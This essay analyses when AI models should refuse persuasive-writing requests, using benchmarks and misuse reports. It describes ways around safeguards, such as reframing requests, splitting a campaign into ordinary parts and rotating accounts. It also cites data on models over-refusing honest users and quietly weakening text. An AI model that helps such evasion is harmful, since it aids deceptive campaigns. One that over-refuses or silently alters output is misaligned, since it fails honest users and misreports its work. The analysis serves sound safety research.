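This information helps a model check facts more than intentions. A fraudster can name a real charity, and an employee of that charity can still send a misleading letter. The system prompt is also unverified unless the developer has checked the company that wrote it. So the third step is roughly right about a user's intentions, but wrong if it means a model can't check anything.

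### Whether honest users give the same reasons

The fourth step is a claim about how people behave and is the hardest to assess without data. Teachers need examples of smears, and debaters argue for positions they reject. But many honest users may never explain why they want a text, since people rarely justify an ordinary writing task.

Explaining an honest purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* tested four models on 100 harmless prompts, three times each, with and without that phrase. The phrase made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. The test was small and the models are now old, but the result is consistent with how GPT-5.5 treated self-described campaigners in Kanke's test. People who learn that a true explanation leads to a refusal have a reason to leave it out, or to give a false one that works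 better.

Dishonest users don't always hide their purpose. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement openly asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit a politician. So even if honest and dishonest users could give the same context, one group may give it much more often. The context would then be some evidence of a user's intent, and how strong it is would depend on how often each group gives it.

### A worked example

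Suppose one request in 100 is misuse, meaning the user wants to use the text to deceive or harm people. Half of the dishonest users ask in openly manipulative words, as do 0.1% of honest users, perhaps because they study propaganda. Of both honest and dishonest users, 2% say they are coaching debaters. These invented figures show how the same words can be strong evidence at one time and weak evidence at another.

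Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are misuse and 99,000 are honest. Dishonest users send 500 of the openly manipulative requests and honest users send 99, so 83% are misuse. Dishonest users send 20 of the coaching requests and honest users send 1,980, so 1% are misuse.

The same calculation works with odds:

*odds of misuse = (1 ÷ 99) × (share of dishonest users who ask this way ÷ share of honest users who ask this way)*

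For the openly manipulative requests, the second ratio is 50% ÷ 0.1%, or 500, which makes the odds 500 to 99. For coaching requests, it is 2% ÷ 2%, or 1, so the odds remain 1 to 99. A coaching request therefore provides no evidence about the user's honesty, even if the model interprets it perfectly.

Now suppose dishonest users notice that models refuse open requests, and 480 of them switch to the coaching framing, so that half of all dishonest users use it.

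| Kind of request | Honest users | Dishonest users before | Misuse before | Dishonest users after | Misuse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly manipulative | 99 | 500 | 83% | 20 | 17% |
| Coaching | 1,980 | 20 | 1% | 500 | 20% |
| Anything else | 96,921 | 480 | 0.5% | 480 | 0.5% |

The words of the requests mean the same as before, and honest users haven't changed their behaviour, but a coaching request is now 20 times as likely to be misuse. A developer who still refuses only open requests would now stop 20 dishonest users and 99 honest ones.

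Whether a 20% chance of misuse justifies a refusal depends on what is at stake. Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every measure against misuse also hinders good uses. They propose multiplying two ratios. One compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from honest use. The other compares how strongly a measure affects each of them. If a refusal completely prevents both the harm and the benefit, the calculation here reduces to a simple rule. Refusing is worthwhile when

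*(misuse requests ÷ honest requests) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of an honest use) > 1*

After the switch, there are about four honest coaching requests for every dishonest one. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if the average misuse does more than four times as much harm as the average honest use does good. Before the switch, the threshold was 99 times. A scam letter that costs someone her savings could easily pass the lower threshold, but an unfair jibe at a fictional debater probably wouldn't.

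The harm in this calculation should include only what the refusal would prevent. A dishonest user who can write the jibe himself, or get it from another model, does the same harm after a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend comparing a model's risk with the risk from existing models and other tools. One reader of AI Snake Oil objected that this sets too low a standard, because a company has good reasons not to be a source of harm even if other sources exist. That may justify a refusal even when it wouldn't reduce the harm.

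### A limit on any policy

The fifth step needs qualifying, because a policy doesn't have to serve honest and dishonest users equally. A developer can refuse the kinds of request that dishonest users make more often. A short derivation shows how much this can achieve.

Let *x* stand for everything the model sees when it decides, including the request and any explanation. *P(x)* is the share of honest requests that take the form *x*, and *Q(x)* is the share of misuse requests that do. The policy serves *x* with probability *s(x)*, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding up over all possible requests gives the share of honest use served, *H*, and the share of misuse served, *M*:

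*H = Σ P(x)s(x)* and *M = Σ Q(x)s(x)*

The gap between them is

*H − M = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] s(x)*

The gap is largest when the policy serves every form that is more common among honest requests and refuses the rest. It then equals the total variation distance between the two groups:

*d = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|*

The half is there because each set of shares adds up to 1. If honest requests are more common in some places, misuse requests must be more common elsewhere by the same total, and the sum counts both differences. The distance is 0 when the two groups make identical requests in identical proportions, and 1 when no form of request occurs in both. Since no policy can make the gap larger than *d*,

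*M ≥ H − d*

If a policy serves 95% of honest use and the distance is 0.2, it must also serve at least 75% of misuse. It might serve more, because the policy that achieves the full 0.2 gap may serve a different share of honest use. This limit holds however intelligent the model is and however common misuse is.

In the worked example, the distance is about 0.5 both before and after the switch, if all the "anything else" requests look alike. The switch gives half of the dishonest users a better disguise, but still not a very good one, because few honest users mention coaching. A developer could refuse both open and coaching requests, which would stop 52% of misuse and still serve 97.9% of honest use. This would mean refusing 2,079 honest requests along with 520 dishonest ones.

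Dishonest users are hardest to tell apart from honest ones when they ask for what honest users usually ask for, in the usual way. They can do this without any pretence by splitting a campaign into ordinary requests. If a deceptive agency and a residents' group request the same library leaflet in the same words, the distance between their requests is 0, and any policy must serve both groups at the same rate.

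A developer can still reduce harm within this limit. The limit counts every misuse equally, so a policy that serves 75% of misuse might still prevent most of the harm if the worst requests look least like honest ones. This is probably true of calls for mass murder. A dishonest user may also get the text and still fail. Narayanan and Kapoor note that email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing emails whoever wrote them.

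Refusal rates do not show how closely producing persuasive text is linked to misuse. To measure that, a developer would need to know which past requests were misuse, but it usually learns this only about the people it catches, who may be more careless than the rest.

### What changes the limit

A developer can better distinguish honest from dishonest users by looking at more than one request. Suppose that 20% of honest users' requests and 40% of dishonest users' requests are for short comments to post online. A single request is then weak evidence about the user. Over 50 requests, an honest account would average 10 requests for such comments and a dishonest one 20. If each request were independent of the others, flagging every account with 15 or more would catch about 95% of the dishonest accounts and 6% of the honest ones.

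Even so, if one account in 100 is dishonest, only about 14% of the flagged accounts would be dishonest, so someone would have to review them before suspending anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such reviews to be much easier than judging one request at a time, partly because an analyst may find the finished campaign online, which is evidence of the user's intent. Anderljung and Hazell likewise suggest investigating users who repeatedly produce text that could serve for spear phishing. A dishonest user can respond by splitting the work across several accounts, which shortens each record and reduces the distance again.

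Verified identity adds information that a user can't type in. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and giving people access to particular categories of knowledge once they have proved who they are. He estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. For more dangerous knowledge in biology, a developer could require an existing certificate for handling dangerous organisms safely.

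This would work less well for persuasive writing, because no certificate shows that someone will campaign honestly. The agency that invents forty residents might be a registered company with real employees that would pass an identity check. Verification could still deter some people and help investigators find the others, but it would also link users' names to their political writing. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks.

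The limit also doesn't apply if the model can change the output, because the derivation assumes that a model either writes the requested text or refuses. A model can instead write something that meets an honest user's need but is less useful to a dishonest one. For a teacher, a labeled example does this, at least until someone removes the label. In the fundraising example, the model could decline to invent patients' stories or survival figures. This would make little difference to a real hospital, which has its own, but would be a small obstacle for a fraudster, who would have to make them up.

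### Comparison with weapons and malicious code

None of the five steps applies only to persuasion. Wybitul's example concerns viruses, and Anderljung and Hazell also mention a question about the best ways to hack a network, which might come from a criminal or from a professional looking for weaknesses to fix. Refusals of persuasive writing may therefore be brittle, but no more so than other refusals. Four differences could make them more brittle.

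Technical instructions have to be specific, because a recipe with the wrong quantities fails and one wrong line can stop a program from running. If a framing makes the model vague about such details, the user recovers little of value. A speech can still work after heavy rewording, so a framing can recover more usable versions of it. But a persuasive text is often tied to one audience and one target. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models' refusals to help people evade unjust or absurd rules, counts a request as dual use only if someone could extract dangerous knowledge from the answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different setting. A method for making explosives would meet that test, but a smear against one town's mayor rarely would.

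The danger of a technical answer also lies largely in its facts, which developers can try to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues describe imposing limits in the training data, the model itself, and the filters around it. Wybitul notes that many methods for removing knowledge after training only hide it, and that side effects are hard to avoid. Persuasion often has no separate body of knowledge to remove, because writing a smear takes many of the same skills as writing a justified complaint. Malicious code falls in between, since it may depend on the details of a particular flaw but also on ordinary programming.

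The number of honest users also varies by subject. Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that would require verification for every question about pathogens, and estimates that it would affect only 0.85% of queries to a chat model. For comparison, he cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for an existing set of safety filters. A similar rule for persuasive writing would cover job applications, advertisements, appeals and complaints, and would surely affect far more people. That would not be true of a rule limited to recruiting pamphlets, which few honest users need. Security work also has many honest users, so in this respect persuasive writing differs less from malicious code than from pathogens.

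Finally, developers seem to invest more in preventing technical misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes developers who plan stronger safeguards, such as monitoring and refusal training, as their models approach thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that a model may not need heightened protections if it lacks the capabilities needed for severe harm. An ordinary misleading leaflet would hardly count as severe harm. However, Google does test its models for harmful manipulation, so the difference in investment is one of degree, and developers could change it.

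### What refusal rates can show

In the closest comparison by subject, Kowal and colleagues found a gap between GPT-4o's refusals to help with crimes and its refusals to advocate them. But they used plain requests, so the gap can't show which refusals are easier to overcome. The lab-assignment test by Saebo and colleagues showed, for one model, that classroom framings can also work outside persuasion.

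The broadest comparison by category is now dated. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sent 440 potentially unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, to 56 models. They trained a smaller model on human judgments to classify whether each reply gave substantial help. A reply with a disclaimer could still count as help, so labelled compliance would count too.

On average, models fulfilled between 74% and 80% of requests in the three least refused categories, which were promoting a religion, promoting an ethical belief and giving legal advice. They fulfilled 9–11% of requests involving harassment, sexual crimes or crimes against children. But persuasive writing also appears in other categories. Most models fulfilled few or none of the requests for insults, threats and defamation, and some of the requests classed as fraud were for deceptive letters. An average for "persuasion"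 would depend mostly on which of these categories a researcher included.

A low refusal rate can also be intentional. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of all requests, compared with 11% for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to the more permissive rules that OpenAI published in May 2024, and they link those rules to more fulfilled requests in categories such as promoting political beliefs. A pamphlet for a church or for vegetarianism is ordinary writing, and if a model writes one when asked plainly, there is no refusal for a framing to overcome.

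Xie and colleagues tested one framing by rewriting the requests as role-play for eight of the models. The change in the share of requests fulfilled ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 30. They report this effect only for all 44 categories combined, so it can't show whether role-play increased fulfilment more for persuasive writing than for technical instructions.

The claim that refusals of persuasive writing are *especially* brittle is therefore unproven. Testing it would require comparing recovery rates for requests of similar severity in each field, and checking that the recovered instructions work, the code runs and the text still persuades.

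## Alternatives to refusing on the wording of a request

A developer whose model complies when a refused request is reframed could train it to refuse more often. The model would probably also refuse honest users more often, and a test of only harmful requests can't measure that.

### What extra refusals cost

Quelle and colleagues added two sets of control claims to InfoOps Bench. One contains 50 accurate and uncontroversial statements about the countries and topics in the state propaganda, for example that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other contains 50 accurate statements critical of China, for example that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The models received each claim in the same four prompts used for the propaganda.

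The researchers call the gap between two of the resulting compliance rates a model's discrimination:

*discrimination = compliance with harmless claims − compliance with state-media claims*

A model complies, as before, only if it keeps the claim at full strength or makes it stronger.

| Compliance | State-media claims | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
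| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% | 29 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% | 24 |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% | 5 |

A low compliance rate alone is not very informative, because a model that refused every request would have the lowest rate possible. Its discrimination would be 0, the same as a model that complied with every request.

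Discrimination weights both kinds of error equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini score almost the same, but Haiku complies less often with both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100 promotes a state-media claim and the rest are harmless. Out of 10,000 requests, Haiku would comply with 25 fewer harmful ones than GPT-5.4 Mini and about 2,570 fewer harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 100 harmless requests to each harmful one.

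Quelle and colleagues explain that Haiku's 70% comes from unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge model counted as toning the claim down. Harmless users lose little from this because they can delete the advice. An outright refusal would hurt them more, but the compliance rate doesn't distinguish refusals from added advice.

Another weakness of the measure is that a model's discrimination depends on which accurate claims the researchers choose, and some, such as a post about the Olympics, are easy to comply with. Kimi K3 ties for the best discrimination, but it complied with accurate claims critical of China no more often than with propaganda, partly because its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of those critical of China. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model,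 treated the two sets almost the same.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a similar pattern by changing only the country in a request. Chinese-developed models refused more often when a political activity concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. A call to attend a rally is persuasive writing, so these refusals burden honest organisers. They are also hard for outsiders to measure because, as the researchers point out, only the user who made the request sees a refusal, whereas anyone can find and count the posts a platform deletes.

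Most leading models now refuse few ordinary political requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3 on requests for one side of a political question. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 85% of requests from self-described campaigners in DeflectBench, but those requests were for fallacies.

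Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. This is good evidence that a model can refuse election misinformation without refusing honest campaigners, at least when the two are easy to tell apart, although Anthropic wrote the requests and set the standard for an appropriate response. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the rates fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

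### Judging the answer instead of the request

A developer can train a model to consider whether its answer would be harmful, rather than whether the request sounds harmful. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. In the paper's example of the problem this is meant to solve, OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

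Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that consult written safety rules and then choose one of three replies: a full answer, a general answer without the risky details, or a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. In the second, the model writes its own replies, and graders score each from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*. The reward is

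*r = h × s*

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A refusal that offers something useful can also earn a good reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 gave safe replies to dual-use requests 9 percentage points more often, and its safe replies were more helpful. But the two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so a fairer comparison is between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. Human reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse.

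These prompts concerned crime, erotica, hate speech and private information, so the results may not carry over to persuasion. A model can make an answer about a weapon safer by leaving out details. Leaving details out of a smear doesn't make it safer, and may even make it more effective, because the target has nothing specific to deny.

A developer would need to test the persuasive text itself, such as by checking whether it invents evidence, impersonates a real person or calls for violence. Identical attacks would then get the same result whether the user asked for them plainly or as a debate coach's example. The developer would still have to decide whether the model should write such attacks for everyone or refuse everyone, including teachers. No test of the text can stop the café owner's agency from getting its library leaflet.

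OpenAI's method also takes into account what users say about themselves. Under its rules, the model should refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the answer would otherwise be allowed. A user who doesn't mention a harmful intention can therefore still get more help than one who does.

Later tests show that models often fail to judge their answers well. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with four rewordings of each ambiguous version. Across 20 models, all five wordings of an ambiguous request got safe answers in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, only some did, so small changes in wording still matter.

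The graders judged 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The figure was 19% when a model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that concretely. Being vague is therefore often not enough to make an answer safe, but these figures don't show that it makes an answer worse, because models may have chosen general answers for the riskiest requests.

When Uppaal and colleagues later showed GPT-5.4 requests it had answered unsafely and asked how a model should respond, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. So better recognition of harm would not fix this kind of failure.

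Other work suggests that the skill is still uncommon. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that accept images as well as text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completions, at 7.9%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and adjusts the model's internal states so that refusals come with explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Complying in altered form

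A model can also write the text but label it, correct it or tone it down. GPT-5.6 Sol did all three on InfoOps Bench. It flagged the claim as false or questionable in 62.5% of its replies and kept the claim at full strength in 44.5%, so at least 7% contained both the full claim and a warning. The benchmark counts those replies as compliance, which is fair if the user can cut the warning off but too harsh if the warning is part of the post.

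Operators can sometimes get the model to remove its own warnings instead of doing it by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone linked to Russian state media who, after Claude flagged his claims as unverified, told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A developer can train a model to refuse that instruction but can't stop the user from editing the text himself.

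Altered text also inconveniences honest users. When asked for one side of a political question, the five leading models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* added caveats or opposing arguments in 27–42% of replies. The paper treats these additions as a matter of style. A student preparing for a debate would probably find them a small nuisance, and might even learn from them.

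Quietly weakening a text is worse, because the user may not notice. A residents' group that asks for a forceful letter may send a mild one without realising that the model had weakened it, while a propagandist who checks his drafts will notice and try another model. A model that changes what the user asked for should therefore say so.

A model can avoid some of these problems by offering an honest version of what was requested, and the low figure for reframed tasks in OpenSafeIntent gives some reason to think models can do this. For example, a model asked for comments from forty invented neighbours could offer a template for real neighbours to sign. This would satisfy a residents' group with real neighbours. The agency would get only the template, although it could still put false names under it.

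### Looking at more than one request

A provider can look for patterns across a conversation or an account, which matters most when a user splits a task into requests that each look ordinary. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that six of seven AI agents refused 88–96% of harmful computer tasks presented whole but only about 6–17% presented in parts. In the same study, safety filters classified about 97% of the parts as harmless.

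In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used dangerous biology questions to test how much it helps to check more than one request at a time. They rated each detector by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard filter that checked one request at a time reached 0.60 on questions split into parts, and 0.76 after the researchers retrained it on similar examples.

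One monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and passes them together to a model, which decides whether the user has a harmful aim. With a larger model making the decision, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a small retrained filter, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms became much more common when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity.

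The users in this experiment were simulated, and the harmless requests came from the same technical field as the harmful ones, which probably made the task harder than picking out dangerous biology among recipes and emails. Persuasion poses a different difficulty because the monitor collects the requests that look most suspicious, and the agency behind the library campaign might never make one that does. Its forty comments would look suspicious only as a group.

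In one example of such a pattern, an account used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake local news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The operation rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and published the versions under invented reporters' names. An honest newspaper has little reason to do that, even though rewriting a news story is ordinary work.

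Some of the evidence came from outside the account. The sites shared web hosting and published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. In another case, involving a radio station in the Central African Republic, Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from a group that tracks Russian influence. Monitoring requests alone might have missed both.

Wider checks require the provider to store people's conversations, link them and sometimes have an employee read them. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* promises careful human review before severe measures such as suspensions, to prevent false positives. But a reviewer can hardly do this without looking at what users wrote, and most of those users may be honest, as in the earlier example of flagged accounts.

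Political writing makes such records especially sensitive. A government that wants to prevent protests could demand a list of everyone who had asked for help organising one. A provider can reduce the danger by deleting records quickly and letting employees read only flagged conversations, although quick deletion also makes patterns harder to find.

Operators can escape these checks. Anthropic found some who rotated accounts and reached Claude through services that hid their location. A provider also can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

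### Limits on users, volume and skill

Identity checks would make it harder to rotate accounts. Brown and colleagues note that each new account takes an operator time and may require another payment method, and that switching between accounts can itself look suspicious.

But an identity check reveals little about whether someone is honest. Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake social media accounts, to a technology company in Istanbul. Both that company and the French advertising agency could presumably have passed an identity check.

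A limit on volume would have affected the French agency more, since its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The limit would also affect honest news agencies and translation services unless they could apply for an exemption, but the French agency might have applied for one too.

Volume is also a poor guide to influence. Most of the agency's articles drew little response, and Anthropic rated the operation 2 on a scale of 1 to 6 that OpenAI also uses. It rated the Central African operation 4 because a radio station broadcast the material every day. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their work. A broadcaster needs only a few scripts a day, so no reasonable limit on volume would stop it.

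A chat model's developer has little control over distribution once a user has copied the text. OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages, for example, depends on catching the people who break it. Social media companies can remove fake accounts whether a person or a model wrote their posts. A developer has more control when its model can post or send messages itself, because the developer can limit sending without restricting what the model writes.

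In principle, a developer could instead remove the model's ability to write manipulatively, for instance by leaving propaganda out of its training data. But manipulative writing overlaps heavily with ordinary writing, so the model would probably also write worse charity appeals, and it might become worse at recognising manipulation.

### Whether refusals are worth keeping

Refusals can be useful even when people can get around them. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite censorship research that found that making information harder to get deters many people, although determined ones still find it. The comparison with censorship is uncomfortable, but refusals work the same way. Someone who wants to humiliate a former colleague on a whim may give up after one refusal.

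Paid operators usually continue after a refusal, but it can still change what they produce. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he continued the operation using claims from anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the platform.

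Another argument is that refusals expose operators. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo says the operation "revealed a lot" about China's strategy for covert influence. But the user exposed himself by describing the campaign, and OpenAI would have had the same description if ChatGPT had agreed to help. A refusal adds a record of how the user reacts. Someone who rewords a smear after each of five refusals gives a reviewer more evidence than someone who asks once, although an honest novelist might also keep rewording a request.

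Refusals also have an advantage over account checks, because a model can refuse to write a call for a massacre without knowing who is asking or keeping any record. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused almost all such requests when users asked plainly. Refusals work in open-weight models too, at least until someone retrains the model.

The main argument against refusals is that they discourage the wrong people. A volunteer who needs one leaflet may give up after a refusal, while an agency with a client to satisfy will try again or use another model. If most misuse comes from users like the agency and most honest requests come from users like the volunteer, refusing ambiguous requests mainly stops honest work. A stricter model doesn't necessarily solve this, since Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

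Models currently refuse few one-sided political requests, which weakens this argument because few honest users are affected. The burden falls on smaller groups, such as campaigners who mention their job when asking for hard-hitting text and people who ask some Chinese models about politics in China. Refusing to write calls for violence may be worth the inconvenience even if it only slightly reduces their number, because very few honest users need them.

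Whether to refuse the milder requests in between depends on what people do after a refusal. Developers could check their records to see how many users give up, how many reword the request, and how many of those who reword it later turn out to be running a deceptive campaign. If most honest users gave up and most campaign operators got their text on the second try, refusing would do more harm than good.
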